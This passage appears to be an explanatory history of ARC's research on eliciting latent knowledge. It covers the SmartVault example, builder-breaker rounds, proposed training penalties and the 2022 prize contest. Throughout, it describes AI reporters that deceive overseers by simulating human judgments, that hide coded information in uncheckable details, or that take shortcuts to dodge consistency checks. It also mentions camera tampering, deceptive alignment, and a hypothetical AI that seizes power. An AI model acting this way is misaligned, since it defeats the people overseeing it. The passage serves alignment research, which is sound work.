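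This is still only an intuition, and many worst-case guarantees in machine learning are impossible. If an adversary can choose each answer after seeing your prediction, you can't predict well. A commenter on Shlegeris's distinctions raised this difficulty, and another replied that it depends on the goal. A program can still guarantee low regret, which means doing almost as well as the best of a fixed set of strategies in hindsight. Suppose ten advisers each make 10,000 yes-or-no predictions. A standard method that weights them by past success makes, in expectation, at most about 107 more mistakes than the best adviser, whatever the sequence of answers. This guarantee holds even if every adviser is bad, though the program will then be bad too.

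The second commenter hoped that keeping a robot from deliberately murdering its owner might be a similarly sensible goal in the worst case, though whether it was feasible remained to be seen. ARC's requirements are similar in that an aligned model doesn't have to be good at everything. It only has to keep up with the unaligned benchmark and not turn against its makers.

Christiano told Filan that he wanted to extract what an unaligned agent would have learned without also getting its aims. MIRI's researchers doubted that developers could separate the two, because they thought an agent's intelligence develops in the service of some goal, so its abilities and intentions may be inseparable. If that is right, a worst-case method for systems like today's probably doesn't exist, however preventable the failure feels. Christiano gave about even odds that a good algorithm exists for something like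 deep learning. MIRI was very pessimistic, and preferred to find a single task that such a system could do safely at great expense, and then make the world safe.

Christiano said his own odds came largely from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had seemed much harder to him ten years earlier. He also thought that theoretical problems are surprisingly often either solvable or clearly impossible for an understandable reason, and he expected worst-case alignment to behave like a theoretical problem. Modern machine learning rests largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well, so perhaps alignment could too. He thought the main weakness in this reasoning was that the problem is so imprecise. He said it would be crazy to be confident because of these intuitions, but he thought they were enough to justify a gamble.

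### What may change after human level

ARC argued that a method that works for the systems people actually build might not be enough, because it could stop working when people need it most. For example, having people check an AI's plans can keep it safe as long as they understand the plans, but a good record may give no hint that they are about to stop understanding them. Christiano and colleagues feared that methods like this would break down soon after AI reached human level, leaving too little time to develop new ones. They also thought it might be hard to study the problem, or to get clear warnings, until the danger was very close.

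How bad this would be depends on how fast AI improves. Christiano told Filan that his best guess was one to five years between AI that doubles human productivity and AI that makes human labour obsolete. He thought Yudkowsky might see a good chance that it would take only a month. Christiano reasoned from the cost of running AI, which he estimated was halving roughly every year. At that rate, the same budget pays for twice as many AI workers after one year and 32 times as many after five. This growth matters little while AI does a small part of the economy's work, but a great deal once AI workers can replace human ones.

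The argument also depends on warnings being scarce, and Christiano was less pessimistic about this than the ELK report might suggest. In December 2022, he debated the question on Slack with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. Alfour thought researchers couldn't get good feedback on alignment because the concepts are abstract, people are bad at agreeing about them, and AI systems may store and use information in new ways once they are used outside the laboratory. For example, tools that look only at a system's weights could miss notes it keeps on the internet.

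Christiano disagreed. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking (getting high reward in ways the developers didn't intend) in the laboratory beforehand and measure whether their remedies worked. He gave a better than 50% chance that they could study deceptive alignment in the same way, if it turned out to be a problem. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, developers can check whether they understand the internals of models that aren't yet dangerous. If AI systems often change how they represent information, researchers will have plenty of chances to study such changes before one causes a catastrophe.

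Alfour then described an AI that makes plans and an AI assistant that helps people evaluate them. The evaluations work well for plans that cover a day. Later the planner learns to plan years ahead and proposes a disastrous plan, which the people and the assistant approve. Christiano asked why the planner would learn to think further ahead while the assistant didn't. In his version, the two share one network and see the same data, so what helps one should usually help the other. He said his own work was about the exceptions, where the planner implicitly understands something that the assistant doesn't use when it answers questions. ELK is meant to solve this problem.

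They agreed in principle that ELK would be harder if a single AI system used a simple workspace, even just pencil and paper, to do kinds of thinking that don't happen inside the network itself. The network and workspace together could deliberately disempower everyone without the network representing that fact. A solution that gets a network to report what it knows wouldn't help, because the network wouldn't know this.

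The two also disagreed about how developers would respond to danger. Christiano thought alignment would receive 5–50% of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while Alfour expected more like 1–5%. Christiano expected concern about the risks to delay AI by three to six months if they were significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends badly. He thought a longer delay would be hard for political and social reasons.

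These numbers support part of ARC's argument. Christiano expected that people would have to spend some years trying and failing to find a flaw in even a successful theory, and a delay of one or two years wouldn't leave much time for that if nobody had started beforehand. But if laboratory versions of the main problems are as likely as he told Alfour, researchers can do more of the preparation through experiments than they could if there were no warning.

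### Pen and paper or experiments

Many machine-learning researchers had the opposite worry to Yudkowsky's. They thought that the worst cases might never occur, and that theoretical work provided poor feedback and had only a weak connection to real risks. Christiano divided the researchers at AI companies into two groups. Some thought that the problem wasn't very hard and that the biggest risk was getting the basics wrong. Others thought that nobody knew what would be hard, so the priority was to be ready to collect good data as soon as possible.

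Part of this disagreement was about how strange AI would become. Christiano often imagined systems that reason in very alien ways. More optimistic researchers expected AI to think quickly but mostly in ways people can follow, so that people could judge whether a proposed action was safe. They also worried less about an aligned system being a bit slower or less capable, because they expected developers to hold back rather than risk destroying the world.

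ARC agreed that theory needs feedback and thought its method provided it. Its researchers can test many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one and run an experiment. When an idea is too vague to make precise, they treat that as a failure they can learn from. They can also work on problems that don't show up in experiments because current models are too weak. By the time experiments can easily show these problems, there may be little time left to solve them.

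A test on paper can rule out a strategy in an afternoon, mainly because one failure is enough, but it can't show that a strategy works. One reader of Christiano's methodology post worried that a strategy could work in toy cases but fail in practice. Christiano called it an open question how close a strategy that passed every toy case would be to one that works, though he suspected it would have the right basic shape.

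He also conceded a lot to the experimenters. He thought there was about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work mattered. He told Filan it was fairly plausible that existing methods, implemented well by a competent and careful team, would be enough for a good outcome. If he became convinced of that, he would probably spend his time improving practice. So he was arguing for doing theory alongside experiments, and he disagreed with the experimenters mostly about how much theory is worth doing.

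Christiano and colleagues gave a further reason for starting with the harder problem, which is that it "greatly narrows the search space". A method that must work whatever a network learns can't rely on lucky facts about particular networks, so there are fewer candidates to consider. Success would also carry over to ordinary cases. If $f(\theta, x)$ measures how well a method $\theta$ does in situation $x$, then

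$$\min_x f(\theta, x) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\, f(\theta, x)$$

Any method that is good enough in the worst situation is therefore good enough on average.

The same inequality shows why the search might not find anything. The method with the best worst case may be easier to find than the one with the best average, but it can still be unacceptably bad. One reader who had worked on worst-case methods expected most worst-case assumptions to make alignment impossible. He was more optimistic that assumptions grounded in experiments would keep holding as AI advanced. Christiano himself put the chance of not finding a strategy that met his standard at 50–75%.

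### What a failed search would be worth

Christiano thought the work would be worthwhile even if it didn't produce an algorithm. He expected it would probably still identify some hard cases, meaning simple situations where egregious misalignment feels inevitable. He compared this with P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Theorists hadn't answered it, but they had learned something about why it is so hard to settle.

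*Eliciting latent knowledge* is more specific about the benefits. To its authors, most people who were optimistic about alignment seemed to have one of two hopes. Some hoped ELK would turn out to be easy in practice, perhaps because a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also answer hard ones honestly. Others hoped developers could manage with weaker AI systems, trained on tasks that people can break into understandable pieces, until those systems helped them reach a safer position.

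If ELK looks easy, theoretical work could still help experimenters by showing them how the best strategies might fail, and therefore what to measure, and by giving them alternatives to switch to quickly when a method starts to break down. If developers rely on weaker systems, knowing where ELK fails can help them judge how far to trust techniques such as debate. If they plan to hand alignment research over to AI, having done some of it themselves should help them judge which parts they can safely delegate.

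A failed search doesn't automatically provide all this, because researchers may get stuck without learning why. In late 2021, Christiano and colleagues didn't think anyone had found a counterexample that cleanly captured a fundamental difficulty in ELK. They weren't sure whether there was one, or only a collection of technical problems with particular approaches. They were still optimistic that, by the end of 2022, they would be much closer either to solving ELK or to understanding what makes it difficult.

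Christiano set himself the same deadline. He told Filan that if the theoretical work wasn't going anywhere, he would pretty much know by the end of 2022 and could wind it down. He hoped to have big wins significantly sooner.

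## December 2021: the game played on eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano hoped for early wins on the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which ARC called central to alignment when it published its first technical report in December 2021. Until then, he had described his method as one person switching between proposing an algorithm and telling a story of how it fails. In the report, he and his co-authors assign these two tasks to separate players and work through nine training strategies, none of which they were willing to accept.

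### A diamond, a camera and a search

Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with so many sensors and moving parts that no person can operate it well, so an AI operates it. The AI works much like the system with hacked cameras from Christiano's methodology post. Given the footage so far and a sequence of actions, a model predicts the footage that would follow. A search then picks the actions whose predicted footage people would rate best.

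Some of the AI's action sequences let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or alter the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. Developers could install more cameras or send someone into the vault to look. Christiano and colleagues approve of these precautions but don't want to depend on them. A capable enough AI might fool every sensor at once, or incapacitate the visitor and write the visitor's report itself. They also think something has already gone wrong if people need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

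They propose using information the predictor already has. If it correctly predicts that the footage will show a diamond *because* a robber will alter the camera, it must represent the altered camera somewhere. Anyone can understand that a camera isn't showing what is in the room. If the people judging the footage could get an honest answer about this, they could reject every plan that involves tampering, without understanding how the tampering works.

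### Two reporters with the same training loss

The reporter, the part of the model that answers such questions, is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares all the computation the predictor uses to infer what is happening. Developers can't train the reporter directly on the hard cases, because people would often supply the wrong answers. They can train it on cases where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope it keeps answering honestly in harder ones.

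Write $v_1$ for the footage so far, $a$ for the actions, $v_2$ for the footage that follows, and $z$ for everything the predictor has worked out. A person who sees the footage and the actions answers a question $q$ with $H(q, v_1, a, v_2)$. These answers are the training labels, so training looks for a reporter $R$ that makes the average loss small:

$$L(R) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell\big(R(q, z),\; H(q, v_1, a, v_2)\big)\,\big]$$

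Developers want the reporter to be the direct translator, which converts $z$ into human terms and uses the result to answer questions. For example, people might think of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor tracks what is at each point in space. The direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks which human description fits them.

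They fear the human simulator, a reporter that takes only the footage and the actions from $z$ and computes what a person who saw them would answer. Its output is always $H(q, v_1, a, v_2)$, so its loss is zero. In the training cases people can tell what happened, so the direct translator gives the same answers and its loss is also zero. The two differ only when the footage would fool a person. Then the human simulator answers that the diamond is safe, and the search can pick plans that fool people.

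Mistakes in the labels would break the tie in favour of the human simulator. If people mislabel one question in a million, the human simulator does better on about a thousand of a billion training questions. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this problem aside because they see several promising ways to reduce it. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is better, have AI critics point out possible mistakes, and recheck the few examples that most affect the reporter's behaviour in confusing cases. Even with perfect labels, the two reporters would be tied, so developers would still need a strategy that favours the direct translator, and that strategy should also work with a few bad labels.

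### The rules of a round

One player, the builder, tries to find a training strategy that works. The other, the breaker, tries to describe a case in which it doesn't. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, including how the predictor works and how people answer questions.
3. The builder describes the reporter that training should produce in that case.
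4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that this wouldn't happen, or ask for more detail and look for contradictions.

If the builder wins the argument, the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, the builder can often revise the desired reporter, perhaps by borrowing an idea from the bad one, before giving up the strategy.

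To win, the breaker has to produce a wrong answer and argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. If a model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about diamonds and rooms, it understands whether the diamond is in the room. The diamond is unambiguously gone if a thief swaps it for a fake and runs off with the original, but not if someone replaces its atoms one by one over many years. The best evidence that the model knows its answer is wrong is that it correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event happened.

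Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and don't expect one until someone solves the problem. Christiano made a similar point about ambiguity in the discussion under ARC's announcement of the report, saying he found it easy to construct cases where what happened to the diamond is perfectly clear but no human action could reveal it. Clear cases like these are a good enough guide as long as strategies fail in such obvious ways. They would be a weaker guide near the end of the game, when the players might disagree about whether a model really knew something, though ARC would regard getting that far as major progress.

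### Why a simple predictor is a fair test

In most rounds, the breaker assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a set of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The net gives a probability for every combination of values:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i} P\big(x_i \mid \mathrm{parents}(x_i)\big)$$

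Here the parents of $x_i$ are the variables with arrows leading into it. A variable might be as broad as whether the diamond is in the room or as narrow as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the variables for the actions and the earlier footage, works out the probabilities of all the others (a step called inference), and reads off the later footage. The people in the test case reason with a different Bayes net. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones, while the human simulator does inference in the human net from the footage and the actions.

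One objection is that no real network or person thinks this neatly, and Christiano's earlier failure stories had faced it too. Christiano and colleagues added to his earlier reply that nothing about such a predictor would seem to force a reporter to lie, so it would be strange if a strategy worked for messy predictors but failed for this one. Cotra applied the same reasoning to the people, writing that if we lived in a world where people did reason with Bayes nets, we wouldn't want alignment to fail there.

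A commenter on ARC's announcement asked whether this meant solving only an easy special case. Christiano answered that the breaker had introduced the Bayes nets and that the builder's strategies don't mention them. If the builder beats this test case, the breaker can propose a messier one. Cotra added that Christiano and Xu also use other simple test cases, such as a model that makes deductions from axioms, and that much the same counterexamples apply to them.

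Messiness might still affect when a failure appears. In a deliberately oversimplified example, Christiano and colleagues suggest that a method that works for Bayes nets with up to $10^9$ parameters might keep working for a realistic AI with up to $10^{12}$, because most of the AI's parameters wouldn't belong to one big model of the world.

### Improving the training data

Training on easy questions fails because all the labels come from people who know only what they can see. The builder therefore has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and label the results. Suppose there are a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and uses number 9. An observer checks for numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. Because the operator labels the result, a reporter that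 simulates the observer now gets a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator doesn't.

The breaker replies with a reporter that checks for all hundred and, more generally, does the best inference it can in the human Bayes net, so it can recognize any trick that a human operator could have planned. If the predictor correctly predicts that the trick will leave the footage looking normal, it must have identified the trick, and the breaker's reporter should be able to identify it too. If the predictor misses the trick, the direct translator also gets the answer wrong. The operator's labels therefore give the direct translator no advantage. Later, the AI might use a fact about transistors to corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless to people. The human net doesn't include that fact, so the breaker's reporter reports no tampering.

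The builder next tries to extend the human net with AI assistants that do science, explain what they learn and help the operator invent harder tricks. Methods for training such assistants, including amplification and debate, have problems, but the builder is allowed to assume that they work. The breaker objects, as Christiano had objected to amplification, that gradient descent may learn some things with far less compute than people and their assistants would need. Training a more powerful version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, might take far less compute than training a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. A competitive strategy can't use much more compute than the unaligned benchmark, so the bad reporter only has to do inference in the best human-understandable net achievable within that limit.

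Christiano often imagined the assistants using 10 to 100 times as much computation as the predictor on each example, because the reporter probably needs only a small fraction of the predictor's training data. The breaker wins this round mainly because the builder can't show that people with assistants could learn everything that gradient descent learns, and the size of the budget matters less. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find a good argument that people could learn all of this, which would undermine the counterexample.

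If gradient descent is so efficient, the builder can use it to improve the human net directly. This is imitative generalization, which Christiano had examined in his methodology post, and the builder may again assume that its technical difficulties can be overcome. The breaker's counterexample resembles the one he found there. The net that predicts the footage best may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber", or it may have variables with those names but different meanings, which is worse if nobody notices.

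This is ontology mismatch, a gap between the concepts a model uses and those people use. Christiano and colleagues give significant credit to researchers at MIRI, who had studied the problem long before. The usual example is an AI that represents the world only in terms of atoms, which Christiano and colleagues don't consider very likely. An AI might also predict society's future from unfamiliar principles that never refer to individual people. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models whose workings don't correspond to anything people would recognize as concepts. When they looked inside the language models of the time, they could make sense of some of the structure but little of the rest.

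Even so, people might understand a net that they could never have discovered. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens giving us the code for the simulation we live in. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the rules, but with the code running in front of us, we might find ourselves in it within a few years, and the match might be obvious once we saw it. They aren't willing to assume this, however, and want a description of how people would recognize the right match for any net, at least given enough time. Without one, they would again have to choose between reporters that all seem to answer well.

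A reader suggested training the predictor itself to be easier to interpret. Christiano replied that this might make it much worse at predicting. Neurons that combine several unrelated concepts may work better, so in the worst case developers have to handle them.

### Penalizing the bad reporter

The other strategies try to tell the reporters apart by how they reach their answers. Training minimizes

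$$L(R) + \lambda\, C(R)$$

where $C$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. If both reporters answer equally well, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

Complexity is an obvious candidate for $C$, though penalizing it can select the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor. But the human model stays the same size as the predictor grows, and translation may keep getting harder. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues work this out for the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and infer objects from changes in the counts. The direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind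 of object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so when the objects are large enough, it is shorter than the direct translator and the penalty selects it. Christiano and colleagues admit that their more familiar example, a predictor that models people in a room in ever finer physical detail, "isn't particularly realistic".

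Penalizing computation time looks better for the builder. The human simulator does inference in the whole human net to answer even one question, while the direct translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done. The translator may still have to consult many of the predictor's variables, which could take a lot of computation if there are $10^{13}$ of them. The breaker's reply works only if the human simulator can answer the training questions quickly. Recovering an encrypted message is a hard inference problem, but it might defeat the direct translator as well. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy for someone who knows what happened. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out a clever dataset of such questions, and wrote that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the ones before it.

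### The robber who alters the camera first

The next penalty is based on the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor produces the predicted footage last, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. The builder lets the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read, then penalizes it for all the computation needed to produce them and for its own computation. The penalty on its own computation stops the reporter from reading only the inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

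In a favourable case, a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen tears long after the robber has left. The direct translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor has predicted the theft. The human simulator has to wait for a prediction of whether the screen will tear, because that determines what people will believe. It therefore uses more computation, so a penalty on computation favours the direct translator.

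For the test case, the breaker chooses a predictor so large that considering each additional variable takes a great deal of computation. Any reporter then does better by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument for an answer. The robber in this case is more careful, and first alters the camera so that it will always show the diamond in place, leaving no clue that a person could notice. The robber then decides whether to steal the diamond, and will do so only if nobody can detect the theft.

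The builder wants a reporter that answers "yes, the diamond is there" only when it has an argument that the diamond will be there. Call that event $D$. The breaker proposes a reporter that also answers "yes" when it has an argument that people will *believe* the diamond is there, which is event $B$. Since

$$P(D \cup B) \ge P(D)$$

the bad reporter reaches any given level of confidence at least as early as the good one, and sometimes earlier. In the training cases, people believe the diamond is there exactly when it is, so the extra rule costs no accuracy. If it saves computation even occasionally, the penalty favours it.

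When the careful robber alters the camera, this determines what people will believe, but not yet whether the diamond will stay. The bad reporter stops at this point and answers that the diamond is safe, while the good reporter continues until the predictor has computed the theft.

Even a small chance of stopping early is worth some searching if each further variable takes enough computation, so the shortcut could be worthwhile even if, as the builder could object, it would rarely be useful. The counterexample also has to satisfy the rules about understanding and knowledge. It satisfies the first because the question is plain and the answer is clearly wrong. It is less certain that the predictor knows about the theft, because a predictor trained only to predict the footage doesn't have to work out whether a theft happened once the camera will show the same thing either way. But it does have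 to represent the tampering, and the same shortcut could make the reporter answer questions about the tampering wrongly.

### Checking for details and for consistency

A direct translator works only with the predictor it was made for. It might find the diamond by comparing variables 38 and 187, and its answers would be nonsense for a predictor in which those variables meant something else. The human simulator needs only the footage and the actions, so it works with many predictors. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a guide to the report for lay readers, compares this to testing a supposed translator of Chinese with a recording in Klingon, since someone who translates it as smoothly as everything else is making things up.

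The builder therefore adds a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The logarithm measures the information needed to specify the predictor once the reporter is known. If there are $2^{1000}$ possible predictors and a reporter works with only eight of them, specifying the right one takes 3 more bits instead of 1,000. A direct translator may be long, but it can partly offset its length by helping to describe the predictor.

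The breaker answers with a human simulator that has memorized its predictor. Before each answer, the simulator spot-checks the predictor against its memorized copy and outputs nonsense if they don't match. It therefore works with exactly one predictor, and it needs little extra computation. Memorizing the predictor could still make the simulator too complex, but not if the predictor is large and simple to describe, like a model of countless atoms that all obey the same laws. Christiano and colleagues note that such a model also needs a description of the world's starting state, including the people in it. They doubt that this saves the strategy but don't consider the question completely settled.

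The last strategy compares the reporter's answers across many inputs. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault prevents it, and the vault has a 1% chance of succeeding. The vault also has a 1% chance of altering the camera so that the diamond appears safe. Some plans have a feature $X$, such as repeatedly reading one location in the computer's memory, that helps to corrupt the camera. For these plans, the predictor's estimate of the chance of tampering is 49%. People can see $X$ but don't know that it matters, so their estimate is still 1%.

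The human simulator takes its footage from the predictor, and the diamond appears safe about half the time. It then explains the footage as a person would, who finds tampering and a successful defence equally likely. The two reporters therefore give different patterns of answers over many inputs with feature $X$:

| Chance reported, given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The camera was altered | 49% | 25% |
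| The vault protected the diamond | 1% | 25% |
| Both | About 0.5% | Well under 1% |
| Both, if the two were independent | About 0.5% | About 6% |

The human simulator almost never reports both events, because either one alone explains the footage. Developers could penalize such suspicious correlations even though no single answer looks wrong.

A bad reporter could respond by adjusting its answers to cancel the correlations. To do so, it must predict where people's expectations are wrong, which seems to require running the large predictor on many inputs. The breaker suggests that it could use a model of intermediate size instead. If the human net has size $N$ and the predictor's has size $10^{12}N$, a model of size $2N$ might find enough of the human errors with very little computation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that some way of cheating always exists, since otherwise consistency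 checks would be enough to determine the truth. But they called their argument "very far from watertight", and thought some check might well give the direct translator a large computational advantage.

### Ideas that had not clearly failed

At first, Christiano and colleagues thought the core of the problem was to find any loss that prefers the direct translator to the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to do this in the simplest cases. Their more promising ideas combined those techniques. For example, a strict limit on computation might force even a bad reporter to translate internally before taking shortcuts like the one in the robber case, and imitative generalization might then extract the translation without the shortcuts. They thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for this to work.

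ARC was probably most excited about looking at *why* a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven, and the answers of both the direct translator and the human simulator fit this pattern. The direct translator simply passes the pattern on from the predictor, where it might come from a strong connection between two neurons. The human simulator produces it by searching for stories that people would find consistent. If developers could trace such reasons, they might be able to reject the human simulator even when its answers look perfect. ARC admitted that it couldn't say what a "reason" is, and turned to that question in 2022.

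They also described what they would do if someone gave them a powerful AI and little time to prepare. They would train many reporters with different data and penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that raises an alarm people wouldn't have raised is probably not simulating people. This works only if nobody has trained the reporters to raise alarms, or to disagree for the sake of variety.

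One reader, Ramana Kumar, suggested adding a part that would expose hidden tampering by proposing experiments whose results people would confidently predict wrongly. Xu replied that a sufficiently capable AI could find such experiments even when nothing was wrong, because it understands the world better than people do. If developers ruled out experiments that people don't understand, some tampering would stay hidden. Kumar didn't yet believe that such tampering exists.

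In April 2022, Xu wrote that ARC had spent about nine months on ELK. In his summary, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, he said they had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at about a third.

### Why ARC put so much weight on one problem

Christiano and colleagues thought ELK, the problem of getting a model to answer plain questions honestly, might contain most of what makes alignment hard, even though they don't try to say what people value, what agency is or how an ideal agent should make decisions. They explained why with a deliberately silly example.

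Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes and score each one from 1 to 10. The AI, called Cakey, eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever. To get Cakey's abilities without Cakey, developers could try the following:

1. Use imitative generalization to find instructions that let people with AI assistants bake equally good cakes.
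2. Use ELK to connect the world model in those instructions, which may be impossible to read, with things people care about, such as whether anyone is still alive.
3. Have people use this knowledge to score possible futures, mainly by whether humans stay safe and keep their options open.
4. Train a new AI on those scores.

After looking for hard cases in each step, they believed that much of the difficulty was in the second step. They also thought a solution would help with deceptive alignment. A deceptive model and an honest one can have the same training loss, just as the two reporters do, so finding a penalty that favours the direct translator might help them find one that favours the honest model.

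The plan needs ELK only for unambiguous facts, because people can leave harder questions to their future selves. Someone might compare two possible versions of themselves tomorrow, one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and delegate to the one who has eaten. That future self chooses the next delegate, and so on, until one is wise enough to judge the long-term results. The AI would predict these choices and act on them now.

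ELK in this narrow form wouldn't flag manipulation that nobody notices, such as a ten-second advertisement that might lead someone to devote their life to making paperclips five years later. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tentatively suggests considering all the other advertisements the person could just as well have watched. If almost none of them lead to a love of paperclips, the AI should discount the one that does. Wei Dai asked why this wouldn't also filter out a friend's good arguments. Christiano replied that it would filter out anything from the environment that significantly changes a person's values, unless the person specifically wants it. The scheme wouldn't help people who can't tell whether a friend is helping or manipulating them.

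MIRI's researchers had other doubts about the project. Cotra, commenting on ARC's announcement, said they were quite skeptical that ELK could be solved in the worst case and preferred to encourage AI that thinks more like people. Astral Codex Ten quotes a more specific objection from MIRI's Nate Soares. He expected an AI's abilities to improve suddenly through something other than gradient descent, much as human technology improved through culture rather than genes. The AI might then invent concepts that the reporter can't interpret. If the reporter improved just as quickly, developers would need some way to keep it honest during the change.

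Christiano and colleagues had already conceded part of this. A predictor might do its own learning, for example by training a small model of the objects in front of it, and that model could contain knowledge the reporter never reaches. They had only preliminary ideas for such cases and planned to solve the simpler problem of ontology mismatch first. They didn't know whether that problem made up 50% or 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty.

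## 2022 onward: the prize contest and experiments on latent knowledge

In January 2022, ARC invited the public to play the builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that handled every counterexample ARC had described so far. A strategy could win without solving ELK, as long as the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it.

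Entrants had to account for all the harsh conditions in the breaker's earlier cases, or argue that some of them were impossible or contradicted each other. ARC warned that better training data alone probably wouldn't be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's internal structure as well as its answers.

ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize, which ARC had reserved for a new idea that looked especially promising or could be broken only with another new idea. The number and quality of the entries surprised ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

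### The winning ideas and how they broke

The most popular winning idea grew out of a simpler proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. If two situations produce the same footage, the human simulator gives the same answers about both, while the direct translator can give different ones. But a bad reporter can also give varied answers that aren't true, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the footage.

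Many entrants proposed rewarding *useful* variation instead. A second AI would use the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal activations, and the reporter would get more reward if its answers helped. ARC replied that the reporter could hide a code in its wording. Entrants could block this by limiting the reporter to short answers and checking them for consistency, so ARC described a reporter that hides the code in details people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A hundred independent yes-or-no details like this can carry 100 bits. ARC considered such a reporter a substantial extra assumption, so it gave prizes to proposals that only this kind of reporter could break.

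Another winning proposal required the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and steals the diamond behind it. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt it takes about two milliseconds and goes up between two frames. The direct translator reports the theft every time, while the human simulator reports the first nine and then suddenly answers that the diamond is safe. A penalty on sudden changes would therefore count against the human simulator.

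To apply the penalty, developers need to know when two situations are nearly the same, and the obvious test is whether the predictor's activations are close. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" barely changes its activations but reverses what they represent, so the honest reporter has to change its answer abruptly.

A third group wanted to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. The first predictor might be simple enough that honest translation is the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update. ARC noted that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because dishonesty would take a bigger change. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that gradually mixes in a completely different model of the world. Even if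 the new model has little influence at first, the reporter needs new machinery to translate it, and adding a human simulator for that part may be easier.

ARC broke the other prizewinning families as follows:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | Honest answers may need only a few intermediate results | Sometimes even fewer results settle what people will *believe*, and facts may have no fixed location |
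| Compress the predictor's state first | The compressed state might answer questions but not reveal what people would see | The compressor can simulate a person and keep only that person's view of the world |
| Edit the predictor to change one answer, then check the others | An honest reporter's other answers should change in plausible ways | The reporter reads the edit as a coded instruction and simulates a person who accepts it |
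| Let the predictor hand work to an AI that reasons in human concepts | The predictor saves effort by describing the situation honestly | It describes a fictional computer, so that the other AI runs whatever calculation the predictor needs |

Each of these families had a counterexample. They covered about 90% of the submissions, and ARC didn't report a strategy without a counterexample among the rest. Some counterexamples were weaker than others. For example, ARC wasn't sure that the dishonest compressor could run in a reasonable time. Many of the others depend on human simulation taking much less computation than translation, so that even a disguised or complicated human simulator takes less than an honest reporter. An entrant who could show that this never happens would have refuted many of the counterexamples at once.

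The contest didn't bring the significant progress that Christiano and colleagues had hoped for by the end of 2022, either toward a solution or in understanding why the problem is hard. It gave ARC some new tricks and counterexamples, but Xu still knew of no core obstruction two months after it closed. ARC moved on to other questions during the year.

### What entrants took from the game

ARC also wanted the contest to teach people its method, and it had more success with this aim. One entrant, who entered soon after moving to Berkeley to learn about AI safety, later wrote that most of ELK's value for them came from watching the builder and breaker at work. Having to explain why training might produce a human simulator had helped them understand the alignment problem.

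Holden Karnofsky, who was on ARC's board, estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on his entries. He didn't think he had found anything that would substantially advance alignment, but he now understood the report well enough to nitpick it. ARC would have given him $15,000 if he had been eligible, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Jacob Hilton, who later joined ARC, won $10,000 in the same round and shared another $5,000.

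Other readers praised the report for getting many people to work on one problem at once. One called it an exemplary way to present a concrete problem, but said they gave up after the first few pages because reading it took so much effort. These readers cared enough to enter the contest or write a review, so their views don't show how well the format teaches anyone else.

### Looking for truth in a model's activations

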